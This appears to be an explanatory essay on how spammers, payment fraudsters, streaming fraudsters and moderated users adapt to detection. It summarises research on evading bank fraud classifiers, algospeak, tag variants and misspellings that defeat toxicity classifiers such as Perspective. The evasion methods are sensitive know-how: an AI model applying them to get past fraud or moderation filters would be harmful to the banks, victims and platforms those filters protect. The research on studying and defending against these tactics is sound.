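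Motoyama and colleagues suggest giving everyone a CAPTCHA and saving more intrusive checks for accounts that are about to earn back what the spammer paid for them. For example, if an account became profitable at the 100th spam message, a platform could demand a phone number after the 90th. This works best against bulk spam, because a $5 account is a minor expense for a fraudster who hopes to take $500 from one victim.

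Platforms also differ in how quickly they act. NATO StratCom COE (2024), a research centre that tests social networks by buying fake engagement, found that most platforms struggled to remove fake accounts. X had improved, and removed half of those the researchers identified. An account that survives can be used many more times, so even a fairly expensive one can cost little per use.

### When Twitter banned the merchants' stock

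Thomas, McCoy and colleagues also tested how a mass ban affects the market. They used the accounts they had bought to build a classifier that recognised each merchant's registration software. For example, one merchant's accounts paired names like Wendy Hunt with usernames like WendyHunt5, and another's software completed the sign-up form in a second or less. The classifier found several million accounts. In busy months, these merchants had registered 10% to 20% of all accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam. The researchers estimated the merchants' combined revenue from Twitter accounts at $127,000 to $459,000 for the year.

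Twitter then suspended an estimated 95% of the merchants' accounts, including those not yet sold. Only 0.08% of the suspensions were appealed, and Twitter concluded that 93% of those appeals were fraudulent.

The researchers immediately ordered 14,067 more accounts, and 90% did not work when delivered. One merchant told them that "all of the stock got suspended". Two weeks later they bought another 6,879, of which 54% did not work. Advertised prices did not noticeably rise. But if the advertised price is c, a share d of the accounts don't work, and the merchant won't replace them, each working account costs c/(1 − d). On that basis, a working account advertised at 4 cents cost 40 cents just after the ban and about 9 cents two weeks later.

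The ban destroyed the merchants' stock of accounts, but they still had internet addresses, email accounts and software for registering more. They could also change the patterns that the classifier relied on. The researchers recommended checking accounts at registration, so that merchants could not build up a new stock.

### Old accounts and stolen ones

Merchants advertised some accounts as "pre-aged". The typical account in the study was 31 days old when the researchers bought it, and one merchant's were nearly a year old. Platforms may disable a new account on weak evidence, but they want stronger evidence against an old one because it is more likely to belong to a real person. A buyer who pays three times as much for an old account still pays less per message if it sends more than three times as many. Storing accounts carried little risk, since Twitter eventually suspended only 8% of those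 that stayed dormant.

A stolen account has a real history and real followers. Researchers from the security company Trend Micro and Deakin University studied Twitter for two weeks in autumn 2013 and traced most of the malicious messages they observed to hijacked accounts (*An in-depth analysis of abuse on Twitter*, 2014). Banning a hijacked account also shuts out its owner, whose only mistake may have been choosing a weak password.

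Advertising accounts are especially useful to steal because they can come with a payment card, a record of honest spending and an identity that the platform has already verified. The fake Meta Ads Manager apps were built to steal such accounts. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports another campaign in October 2026, in which criminals looking for advertiser accounts used ads for imitation AI services to collect passwords and login codes. A thief could use each stolen account to pay for more of these ads.

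### Accounts that pass for ordinary users

Spammers can also make an account last longer by changing how it behaves. Early Twitter spam detectors looked for accounts that followed many people but had few followers, or that posted near-identical tweets full of links. In *Die Free or Live Hard?*, Yang, Harkreader and Gu (2011) examined about 2,000 spam accounts and found that spammers worked around these signs by buying followers or trading them with one another, mixing ordinary tweets with the spam, and using software to reword the same message. The detectors' designs were public, but spammers could have learned the same things from Twitter's own enforcement.

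Yang and colleagues therefore judged each feature by comparing what it would cost a spammer to fake with what the spammer stood to gain. A spammer can easily change an account's tweets and follower count. It is harder to arrange for the account's contacts to know one another, as a real person's friends often do, because that depends on what other people do.

By 2017 some spam accounts were hard to distinguish from people. *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci et al., 2017) studied three groups of them on Twitter. One retweeted a candidate for mayor of Rome, another promoted a phone app, and the third advertised products on Amazon. Twitter had suspended fewer than 5% of the accounts in each group. Human reviewers recognised about 91% of older, cruder spam accounts but only 24% of the accounts in these groups.

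The accounts were easier to catch as a group than individually. Cresci and colleagues wrote each account's history as a string of letters, using different letters for tweets, replies and retweets, then searched for long sequences that many accounts shared. Accounts run by the same software share such sequences, which ordinary users rarely do. An operator could vary the behaviour more, but that would take extra work on every account, and the platform may soon ban them.

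### Fake MrBeast promotions on Threads

A spam campaign on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, combines new accounts, stolen accounts and text in pictures. Engadget's *Threads' ubiquitous Mr Beast spam is part of a massive crypto scam* describes the campaign as of July 2026. An account replies to a popular post with a meaningless phrase, such as "pencil shavings curl like thoughts", and a blurry screenshot of a newspaper story. The story claims that the YouTuber MrBeast is giving away money, and the screenshot includes the address of a fake casino website. The site tells visitors they have won and asks for a card number or cryptocurrency wallet to pay out the prize.

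Zach Edwards, a researcher at the security company Infoblox, linked the posts to a network of more than 10,000 such sites. A year earlier, Krebs on Security (2025) had described similar MrBeast promotions on Discord, a chat service, for a network of more than 1,200 sites. Edwards found some of the same domains in both campaigns, but different researchers collected the two counts, so they don't show how fast a single operation grew.

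Engadget identified dozens of accounts posting the spam. Some appeared to be hacked accounts of ordinary users, and others were fairly new and did little else. Meta was removing some of them, yet the screenshots had been appearing for more than a year. Edwards thinks the senders put the web address in the picture because Meta was catching links too quickly, and that they try many variations to see which get the most attention. This explanation is unconfirmed, but both tactics would help each account reach more people before a ban.

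A handful of the accounts received nearly a million views in 30 days. If they had together cost $10, that would be about a thousandth of a cent per view. On a network that recommends posts to strangers, one successful reply can cover the cost of many banned accounts. However, view counts don't measure how many people were scammed, and many of the casino sites had little traffic.

The senders changed accounts and domains but kept their fake news story about MrBeast fairly constant. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes told Engadget that Meta already has models good enough to detect this kind of campaign but had probably not made detecting it a priority.

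## How do payment fraudsters respond when detection improves?

A bank's classifier judges the purchase itself, so a card thief has no text to reword or picture to distort. The classifier has about a second to judge whether the real cardholder is making the purchase. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the trade body compiles from its members' records, says British banks stop about 70p of every £1 that criminals try to take without the account holder's authorisation. Thieves therefore have good reason to look for payments that the classifier will let through.

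### What does the classifier see?

A payment reaches the bank as a short record of the amount, the time, the merchant or receiving account, and the device and internet connection. A €900 payment may be routine for one customer and unusual for another, so the classifier also needs the customer's history. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) lists the kind of features that banks calculate, including the number of payments and total spending over the past hour, day and month, the difference between this amount and the customer's average, and whether the customer has paid this recipient before.

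The threshold for flagging a payment depends partly on how many payments a bank's analysts can inspect. Carminati and colleagues assume that analysts can inspect about 1% of transactions, so the detector flags the 1% with the highest scores. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, at least nine out of ten flagged payments must be genuine.

Email users can report spam within minutes, but a bank often learns of card fraud only when the customer reads a statement and disputes a payment. Card networks typically allow about four months for a dispute. Suppose thieves begin a new scheme on 1 March and most victims complain six weeks later. If the bank retrains its classifier on 1 April, the training data will contain a month of the new fraud, nearly all of it labelled as legitimate. Scam victims can take even longer to report, and UK Finance notes that victims of investment and romance fraud sometimes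 take years to realise what has happened.

In card testing, a criminal with a batch of stolen card numbers makes very small purchases or donations, mostly to find out which cards still work, and gets each result in seconds. This resembles a black-box attack in which the attacker sees only the final label. Here the label is an approval or a refusal, and both are ambiguous. A refusal may mean that the classifier flagged the payment, or just that the card has expired. An approved £1 donation reveals little about whether a £500 purchase would get through. Testing is easier to spot at the merchant's payment processor, which sees dozens of different cards in a few minutes, many of them refused, than at each bank, which may see only one harmless-looking payment.

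### Did chip cards push fraud online?

Displacement is an attacker's move to another scheme, target or platform after a defence makes the old one less profitable. The usual example is criminals' response to chip cards. A card's magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copied code cannot be reused. Criminals can still use copied stripes in countries that have not adopted chips, or use stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by post.

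UK Finance gives these losses, in millions of pounds:

| Type of fraud | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 36.9 | 16.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Remote purchases | 432.3 | 506.4 | 452.6 | 360.5 | 423.5 |
| Transfers by someone who has broken into a bank account | 137.0 | 152.9 | 197.3 | 151.7 | 104.4 |
| Transfers that the victim was tricked into making | No comparable data | No comparable data | 420.7 | 459.7 | 576.4 |

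Counterfeit losses fell by 87% between 2016 and 2025, and UK Finance credits chips for a decline that began in 2008. The evidence that counterfeiters moved to remote purchases is weaker. Such a move should have raised losses from remote fraud, but they were £9 million lower in 2025 than in 2016. The number of cards used for remote fraud more than doubled, from 1.4 million to 3.2 million, but counterfeit cases fell by only about 90,000. Former counterfeiters could therefore explain much of the increase only if they committed remote fraud on a far larger scale than they had counterfeited cards.

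The table starts too late for a fair test, because Britain had largely finished moving to chip and PIN by 2006 and most of any shift would have happened around then. Online shopping has also grown enormously, which would increase remote fraud even without a shift away from forged cards. Total card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025.

Thieves may also respond to better detection by trying more often. Banks stopped £986 million of card fraud in 2016 and £1,333 million in 2025. Attempted fraud (the amount stopped plus the amount lost) rose by 20% over that period, while losses fell by 4%.

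### Passcodes and smaller thefts

The average loss from remote purchase fraud fell from £300 per card in 2016 to £132 in 2025. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks, which criminals now have to get round, but these seem to be only part of the explanation. By UK Finance's own figures, the average had already fallen to about £170 by 2021, and regulators did not fully enforce the new authentication rules for online card purchases until March 2022. Some banks used passcodes before then, but people were also buying more cheap things online.

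Criminals get round passcodes by persuading cardholders to reveal them. A thief who obtains one code can use it to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on the thief's own phone, then pay from that phone. Other criminals sell discounted goods through fake social media profiles. When a customer orders, the seller buys the item from a real shop with a stolen card and keeps the customer's money. If the shop sends the goods straight to the customer, the order its fraud detector checks is a delivery to an ordinary household that wanted the item.

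European rules require "strong customer authentication", which is at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a registered phone. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) concludes that this still works against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. Total payment fraud nevertheless rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, though it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that fraudsters look for payments that are exempt from the check or manipulate customers into completing it for them.

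Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication is often not required, according to Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). Fraudsters seem to favour payments that don't require it, although foreign merchants may be riskier for other reasons too. Such comparisons can be misleading. Bank transfers with strong authentication sometimes had a higher fraud rate than those without it. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that this is probably because banks apply authentication more consistently to large or risky payments.

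### When the customer makes the payment

In an authorised push payment scam, the victim sends the money. The fraudster may pose as a bank employee, sell a car that does not exist or invent an investment fund. Such a scam changes almost everything that a detector built to find intruders relies on:

| Signal | A thief uses stolen login details | A scammer persuades the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Usually unfamiliar | The customer's own phone |
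| Login | Stolen password | Genuine |
| Location | Often unusual | Usual |
| Passcode | The thief has to obtain it | The customer enters it |
| Recipient | New | New at first, familiar after the first payment |
| Amount | Often unusual | May start small and grow |

A scammer gets the customer to make a genuine transfer, whereas a norm-bounded attacker would start with a thief's transfer and adjust it until the classifier accepted it. More training won't help the classifier spot a stranger's device, because none is involved. The bank can still check the amount, the recipient's account and how the customer behaves while paying. UK Finance's members are also testing live signals from mobile networks.

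Scammers can weaken even the remaining signals. Investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal. The scammer may only be trying to build trust, but UK Finance says these payments make the later, larger ones harder to detect. In 2025 the average investment scam involved nearly four payments, and the average romance scam nearly ten. By the second payment the recipient is no longer new, and each payment above the customer's average raises that average, which makes the next one look less unusual.

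Authorised scams cost British victims £576 million in 2025, up 19% in a year, while unauthorised losses fell by 5% to £703 million. If criminals were simply moving between the two, one total should rise when the other falls, as happened in 2025. That was true of two of the five annual changes since 2020, but in the other three the totals moved in the same direction.

The different kinds of authorised scam provide better evidence. In some, the victim means to pay a real person or company, such as a solicitor, and the fraudster supplies a different account number. Banks can catch many of these scams by checking whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the account. Their share of authorised losses fell from over half in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. In purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams, the victim intends to pay the fraudster, so the names may match.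 Losses from these scams rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

Fraud therefore grew where the name check does not help. This is consistent with displacement, but the figures don't show whether the same criminals switched schemes. Some of the scams counted in 2025 began years earlier, because banks record a scam when they confirm it. Since October 2024, British rules have also required banks to reimburse many victims, which gives people more reason to report. The consumer group Which? (2026) points to sharp growth in transfers within the same bank and to other countries, which those rules don't cover. Banks have less of their own money at stake in such payments, though the growth might have other causes. UK Finance also has an interest here, since it wants technology companies to share the cost of scams that start on their platforms.

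Europe shows a similar pattern. Fraudulent bank transfers rose by 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024, according to Central Banking's *Payment fraud rose to €4.2bn in 2024, say ECB and EBA*. The most common method in nearly every country was manipulating the payer, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). But with cards, the fraudster usually made the payment. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from transfer fraud, according to FinTech Global's *Payment fraud hits €4.2bn as criminals adapt to SCA*. Fraudulent payments in Ireland also rose, by more than a quarter in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

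### Four billion streams, thinly spread

A fraudster can also split one large fraud into many parts that each look ordinary. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did this to music streaming services, which pay a small royalty each time someone plays a song. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), describes his methods and quotes many of his emails.

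Smith bought email accounts in bulk, paid people to register them with the services under false names, and ran software that played his own songs continuously. In October 2017 he emailed himself the arithmetic:

52 cloud accounts × 20 bot accounts × 636 songs a day = 661,440 streams a day

At half a cent per play, that would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. But that many plays on a few songs would attract attention. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he complained in 2019.

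Smith first used a music publicist's catalogue, then tried selling streams to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he arranged for the head of an AI music company to supply 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15% of the revenue, whichever was greater. By June 2019 he was reporting income of about $110,000 a month and asking for another 10,000 songs so that he could "spread this out more". In February 2024 he boasted of over 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties.

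A billion streams spread across tens of thousands of songs would give each song an unremarkable number of plays on average. The indictment's figure of only a couple of plays per song is wrong, since even 100,000 songs would average 10,000 each, but that is still ordinary for a song over several years. A classifier that scores songs one at a time therefore has little to find. The fraud was visible in what the songs had in common, such as their owner and the accounts that played them. Smith tried to hide some of those links too, using separate debit cards for the accounts and private networks that disguised their shared location. He moved $1.3 million to the company that supplied the cards.

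Smith still attracted suspicion. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018 and said in October that it would remove all his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. He denied everything and carried on, and the organisation that collects songwriters' royalties kept paying him until 2023. So spreading the streams thinly probably worked by keeping the evidence weak enough to dispute.

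Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy in March 2026, so prosecutors never had to prove the rest of the indictment at trial. He agreed to forfeit about $8.1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. The US Department of Justice announced his 18-month sentence in October in *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years, as Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*.

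### Laboratory attacks on a bank's model

Carminati and colleagues tested whether a thief could use machine learning to choose payments that a bank would accept. They added simulated fraud to about a million genuine transactions from an Italian banking group.

The usual methods for altering images to fool a classifier do not transfer well to payments. They would change the features directly, for example by lowering today's total spending to €300 while leaving the current payment at €500, which no real payment could produce. The attacker can only submit payments, and the bank calculates the features. With the receiving account fixed, the attacker fully controls only the amount and the time.

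The researchers therefore had the attacker train a substitute detector on old bank data. The attacker chose an amount, generated possible times from the victim's past activity, ran each candidate payment through the substitute, and dropped any that it flagged. The table gives results for three of the six bank detectors when the attacker knew nothing about them. The first column comes from a separate test on ordinary simulated fraud.

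| Bank's detector | Ordinary fraud caught | Evasive payments caught | Attacks detected: 20 payments of €2,500 | Attacks detected: 5 payments of €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 96.2% | 37–40% | 93% | 68% |
| Logistic regression (a simple weighted sum) | 46.2% | 0–2% | 0% | 5% |
| Banksealer, which the bank actually used | 11.5% | 5–25% | 6% | 26% |

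The attack raised the share of fraudulent payments that the random forest missed from about 4% to around 60%. Banksealer also did very badly, but its result is weak evidence about evasion because it caught few of the ordinary frauds either. This was partly because the researchers kept the bank's settings and did not tune it as they had the others.

Dividing the theft into smaller payments helped against the two weaker detectors but backfired against the random forest. All 20 payments came from one customer's account, so each gave the bank another chance to detect the fraud, and the bank's detection features included running counts and totals. Smith, by contrast, could spread his streams over thousands of songs and accounts, which the services had to link together first.

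An attacker who knew how the bank calculated its features, or had its training data, did only slightly better than one who knew neither. Only an attacker who knew everything about a detector could evade all six detectors in every test.

The method assumes that the attacker can make payments from the victim's account, can see the victim's past transactions, and has a large set of bank transactions to train the substitute. Criminals who break into an online bank account can usually do the first two, and British banks recorded 37,646 such thefts in 2025. Carminati and colleagues consider the training data the hardest to obtain, because banks guard their data closely. Their attacker had an old dataset from the same bank, and they did not test data from another bank.

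The experiment also kept the bank's detector fixed during the attack. That is common in this research, according to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), although real fraud detectors work on a continuous stream of payments. If the bank retrained its model, the attacker's substitute would become less accurate, though the delay in getting labels would slow this effect.

Carminati and colleagues doubt that criminals would find the attack worthwhile, because a good detector would detect at least two attacks in three and the thief might go to prison. That probably overstates the deterrent for someone who works from another country through other people's accounts. A stronger reason not to bother is that a scammer can instead persuade the customer, who already has access to the account, to make the payment, and needs no bank data to do so.

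## How do people whose posts are moderated get round the filters?

Many people evade filters to discuss sensitive subjects rather than to sell something. On the video app TikTok, someone discussing suicide may write "unalive", and a sex educator may write "seggs", because they expect TikTok to hide or remove videos that contain the usual words. Users call these substitutes "algospeak".

Most of these users earn nothing directly from a post, but some do. *Vaccine Misinformation for Profit*, by Moran, Swan and Agajanian, follows three prominent anti-vaccine influencers on Instagram and describes how such influencers make money from misleading posts.

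People whose posts are moderated can stray much further from the original word than spammers can, because their followers want to understand them and will learn a code to do so. On TikTok, "accountant" can mean a sex worker and "corn" can mean pornography. A spammer writes to strangers who may look at the message for a second, so a misspelt "Viagra" has to be recognisable at a glance.

Some people use coded words in posts that break no rules, because they expect software to misjudge the posts. Others use coded words to spread material that can hurt readers, such as posts encouraging them to starve themselves. The two groups sometimes use the same words, so a filter that looks only at the words can't tell the groups apart.

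### Banned tags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram stopped showing search results for some tags popular in "pro-eating-disorder" communities, whose members treat anorexia and bulimia as reasonable ways to live. People could still put the tags on their posts. Other tags remained searchable, but with a warning and links to help.

Stevie Chancellor, Munmun De Choudhury and their colleagues analysed 2.5 million posts made in these communities between 2011 and 2014. Georgia Tech's summary of the results, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), reports that users mostly stopped using the banned tags but replaced them with near copies, such as "thynspiration" for "thinspiration". Users created an average of about 40 variants for each of the 17 restricted terms, and 107 for one of them.

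Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often. De Choudhury's explanation is that a search now turned up dozens of similar tags that Instagram hadn't restricted, so users found more to look at.

This comparison doesn't establish that the ban made things worse, despite Georgia Tech's headline. The most committed members had the most reason to learn the new spellings, and their posts may have been darker and more popular anyway. The comparison also leaves out people who drifted away after the ban or never found the community because of it. The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to organisations that offer help, or offering recovery-related terms in the search box.

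*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), a study of more than two million Instagram posts, found that variant spellings of restricted tags moved further from the originals over time. In the title, the second tag changes one letter of the first, and the third also adds a letter. Changing one letter is enough to get past a list of exact words, so people must have had another reason to go further, unless Instagram had started restricting the simpler variants too. Posts with more distorted spellings got more likes, and newcomers who used them stayed active longer, so the spelling had probably become a sign of belonging.

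People trying to recover use altered tags as well. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024) counted how often tags appeared together on TikTok. The tag "#edrecocery", a misspelling of "ED recovery", appeared 138 times, 69 of them with the ordinary tag "#recovery". Another altered tag, "#edtt", appeared 39 times, fewer than 10 of them with "#recovery". The researchers searched for both recovery tags and pro-eating-disorder tags, so their sample may exaggerate how much the two groups overlap.

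*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) used GPT-4 to summarise the descriptions of videos with altered tags, and most of the summaries were about recovery and awareness. This is weak evidence, because someone posting harmful advice can also describe it as recovery. Still, if TikTok blocked every altered tag, it would cut off some people looking for support.

### Creators who expect to be misjudged

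In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 TikTok creators who had used algospeak. The creators had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers and made videos about subjects such as sex education, gay and transgender life, comedy and books. One, who taught people about sexual assault, said TikTok had flagged a video as harassment because the word "harassment" appeared in it. A similar video with the word partly censored stayed up. Another creator said TikTok had removed an educational diagram of a vulva while sexually explicit videos remained.

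*They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, a study of language on TikTok, also concludes that the platform's moderation falls disproportionately on marginalised users, who respond by inventing new ways to speak.

The interviews can't show how often TikTok makes such mistakes, because the researchers chose creators who used algospeak and had only those creators' accounts of why their videos disappeared.

The creators didn't know the reasons either, so they guessed. Many believed that TikTok mainly checked written text, so they used codes in captions but said the ordinary words aloud. Others thought it monitored speech, and one whispered words such as "vulva". Some wrote "fake body" on harmless videos of people in revealing clothes, believing this would stop the software from treating them as nudity. One creator discussed abortion rights openly and was surprised that others thought they needed a code.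 A TikTok spokeswoman has called users' fears misplaced, since many popular videos deal with subjects close to sex.

Creators can go on believing a wrong guess about the filter for a long time. Suppose TikTok wrongly removes 5% of a creator's videos at random. After one removal the creator starts writing "seggs" instead of "sex", which makes no difference. The chance that the next ten videos all stay up is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and if they do, the creator will probably credit the new spelling. To find out whether it works, the creator would have to post many similar videos with and without it, and risk more removals. Cutwail's customers could test their spam on a private copy of SpamAssassin, but a TikTok creator has no copy of TikTok's filter and usually has an audience to lose.

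Anti-vaccine users have acted on guesses too. In 2022 the watchdog group Media Matters reported that some were adding Instagram's "Let's get vaccinated" stickers to their posts because they believed the stickers protected them from moderation. Users who weren't posting about vaccines then copied them. One account holder told Coda Story, a news site, that she used pro-vaccine hashtags because Instagram was censoring her own side's. Those hashtags would also show her posts to people who follow the other side, so using them could be worthwhile even if she was wrong about the censorship.

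Users' expectations can change their behaviour even when a platform's rules stay the same. *Dodging the algorithm*, an opinion column in the student newspaper The DePaulia, says many TikTok users have censored themselves more carefully since American investors took control of the company in January 2026. This is the columnist's impression, and even if it is right, it would not show that TikTok had changed its filters.

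### Vaccine posts and extremist propaganda

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people who spread false claims about vaccines wrote "vaccine" as "vachscene" or "wax seen", and called the CDC, the US health agency, the "Seedy Sea". The fact-checking site PolitiFact, which collected these examples, points out that a shared code can build trust among those who understand it. A complicated code also confuses everyone else, which limits how far the false claim can spread.

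Platforms try harder to remove posts by supporters of ISIS. Ayad (2020), in *The Propaganda Pipeline*, cites Facebook's report that over two years it had deleted 99% of terrorism-related posts, about 26 million items, before anyone reported them. Like Google's figure for ads, this can cover only posts the company recognised as terrorism-related. Ayad, of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, examined a network that was still operating.

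According to MyJoyOnline's *ISIS still evading detection on Facebook, report says*, a study followed a network of 288 Facebook accounts for three months. The network mixed its propaganda with recordings of real television news and the BBC News theme music. It also hijacked other people's accounts and posted videos teaching supporters to do the same. Its material received tens of thousands of views, at most a few hundred per account, which is a small audience for Facebook, but a group doesn't need a large audience to find recruits.

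*Sophisticated tactics by online ISIS groups evade platform policies*, by Ayad at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes how ISIS supporters chose different tactics for different platforms, such as an emoji code they used on Facebook but not on the messaging app Telegram. A code makes posts harder for followers to read, so supporters have little reason to use one where they don't expect moderators to remove the plain words. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, lists five newer tactics used by ISIS supporters, in addition to six that ISD identified in 2020.

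A coded post may stay up because moderation is weak rather than because the code fooled a filter. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) examined how far-right users attach hateful messages to popular sounds on TikTok. Very few of the videos later disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit in the words or the audio. The researchers suggest that TikTok relies heavily on users to report such videos, and people who enjoy them are unlikely to do so. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* covers a later ISD study that tracked the group's accounts on seven services, and blames platforms for cutting their moderation.

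### A code has to be understood

The watch seller's customers can understand an email at a glance, but readers have to learn a code before they can understand posts that use it. A rough measure of a code's value is the share of posts that stay up multiplied by the share of readers who understand them. The percentages below are invented.

| How the post names its subject | Posts that stay up | Readers who understand | Product |
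|---|---|---|---|
| The usual word | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| A brand-new code | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| The code once followers know it | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| The code once the filter knows it too | 20% | 90% | 18% |

When people replace a banned word with a new code, hardly anyone can read it at first. The code becomes more useful as more people learn it, but each public use also gives the platform another example of it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) studies this trade-off and proposes a measure of how far a writer can alter a text before readers stop understanding it. That limit depends on the context that readers share.

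Daniel Klug, one of the researchers who conducted the TikTok interviews, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that "the platform learns" and that users then move to new codes, images or gestures. There is some evidence for this. Before the interviews, the researchers searched TikTok for 70 well-known examples of algospeak. Three of them, including two codes for suicide, returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a helpline number.

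TikTok could presumably have blocked the other 67 too, since the researchers had found them in news articles and public posts. But many of these codes have innocent meanings, and people also use them for innocent purposes. Unlike the encoded letters that Hotmail learned to detect, "seggs" is poor evidence of a broken rule, because sex educators use it too. A filter that penalised the word would penalise them, as they fear.

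Communities can replace text with images. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how pictures of fawns came to be used to romanticise frailty, and how quickly such associations change. A filter trained on old videos would miss the new signals, as would some potential members, who have to spend time in the community before they recognise them.

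Known codes account for only part of the harmful material that filters miss. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos that the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai had recommended to teenagers. At least 11% had a coded term in their title, captions, on-screen text or speech. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could count only codes they recognised.

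### Random homophones on Weibo

On Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, users also have to avoid state censorship. Many Chinese characters sound alike, so users can replace a censored word with one that sounds similar. The word for "harmonise", a slang term for censorship, sounds almost the same as "river crab", so users wrote "river crab" to complain about censors. Once the term was widely known, censors could add it to their list of blocked words.

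Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, tried to avoid this by varying the substitute. The Weibo posts they collected contained 12,166 different characters but only 419 basic sounds, ignoring tone, or about 29 characters per sound. Their program generated combinations of characters that sounded like the censored word, ranked them by how common the characters were, and picked one of the top 20 at random. The result was often meaningless as written, but a reader who sounded it out could recognise the original word.

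The researchers took 608 posts that Weibo had already censored and published both the original and altered versions from new accounts. They checked every minute for 48 hours whether each post was still up. Weibo eventually censored about the same share of each version, but the altered posts lasted three times as long. Lantern's summary of the study gives the averages as 3.9 hours for altered posts and 1.3 hours for originals. Some altered posts lasted far longer than others.

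Weibo used both automatic keyword checks and human censors. The homophones probably got posts past the software, and the censors found those posts later. A delay of two or three hours matters much more to someone announcing a protest that afternoon than to someone who wants a permanent record.

To test whether people could understand the posts, the researchers showed them to native Chinese speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A majority of readers understood 99% of the posts. However, the instructions had told them that some words were homophones, a hint that ordinary users would not have.

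Weibo couldn't simply ban every homophone, because many are parts of ordinary words. The researchers estimated that a ban might block 20 million innocent posts a day, a fifth of the total. Checking by hand would take 15 hours of work a day for each censored keyword, so 1,000 such keywords would need nearly 1,900 people on eight-hour shifts. This estimate predates language models that can judge a word from its context, and they might now do much of the checking.

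Codes that people invent may be easier to catch than computer-made ones. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the human-made substitutes were more entertaining and appropriate, but an automatic decoder found them more easily. A nickname works because it has some connection to the person it refers to, and software can look for that connection too.

Weibo users surveyed in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) rated satire, acronyms and homophones as the most effective of 14 methods for evading censorship. The survey did not test whether the methods work. Satire has an advantage over misspelling because it need not contain an altered word for a filter to find.

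### Human spellings and machine-made ones

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected misspellings that people actually use, whereas researchers often test filters with misspellings generated by a program. They built their tool, Anthro, on Soundex, an old system for matching surnames by sound. Soundex keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into numbers, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Anthro also recognises look-alikes such as "0" for "o". It extracted over 600,000 altered spellings from more than 18 million sentences.

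Le and colleagues compared Anthro with three programs that make up their own alterations. They checked how many of the altered swear words had been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters. They then used all four to attack RoBERTa, a language model trained for this test to detect abusive text, with and without cleaning the altered text first. The cleaning removed accents, replaced look-alike characters and corrected spelling. The success rates are averages over three datasets.

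| Method | Main source of alterations | Found on Reddit | Attacks that succeeded | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Imitated typing errors | 52% | 79% | 64% |
| VIPER | Added accents | 1 of 31 | Nearly 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | Look-alike characters | 0 of 31 | 44% | 2% |
| Anthro | Spellings people had used | 82% | 85% | 84% |

VIPER looked very effective until the researchers removed the accents, which a defender can easily do. Spellings that people came up with stayed much more effective because they follow no fixed rule. A spelling corrector can undo two swapped letters, but it may not recognise a word with one vowel repeated four times. Anthro's high score on Reddit is less surprising, since it took its spellings from online comments.

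Anthro's attacks are still more methodical than anything an ordinary user does. It finds the word that most affects the classifier's score, tries several human spellings and keeps the one that works best. Le and colleagues also tested Perspective, Google's widely used tool for scoring the toxicity of comments. When they replaced up to half of a comment's words with human spellings chosen at random, Perspective's precision fell from 0.95 to 0.82. It fell much further, to 0.12, when an algorithm chose the most damaging spellings from Anthro and TextBugger together.

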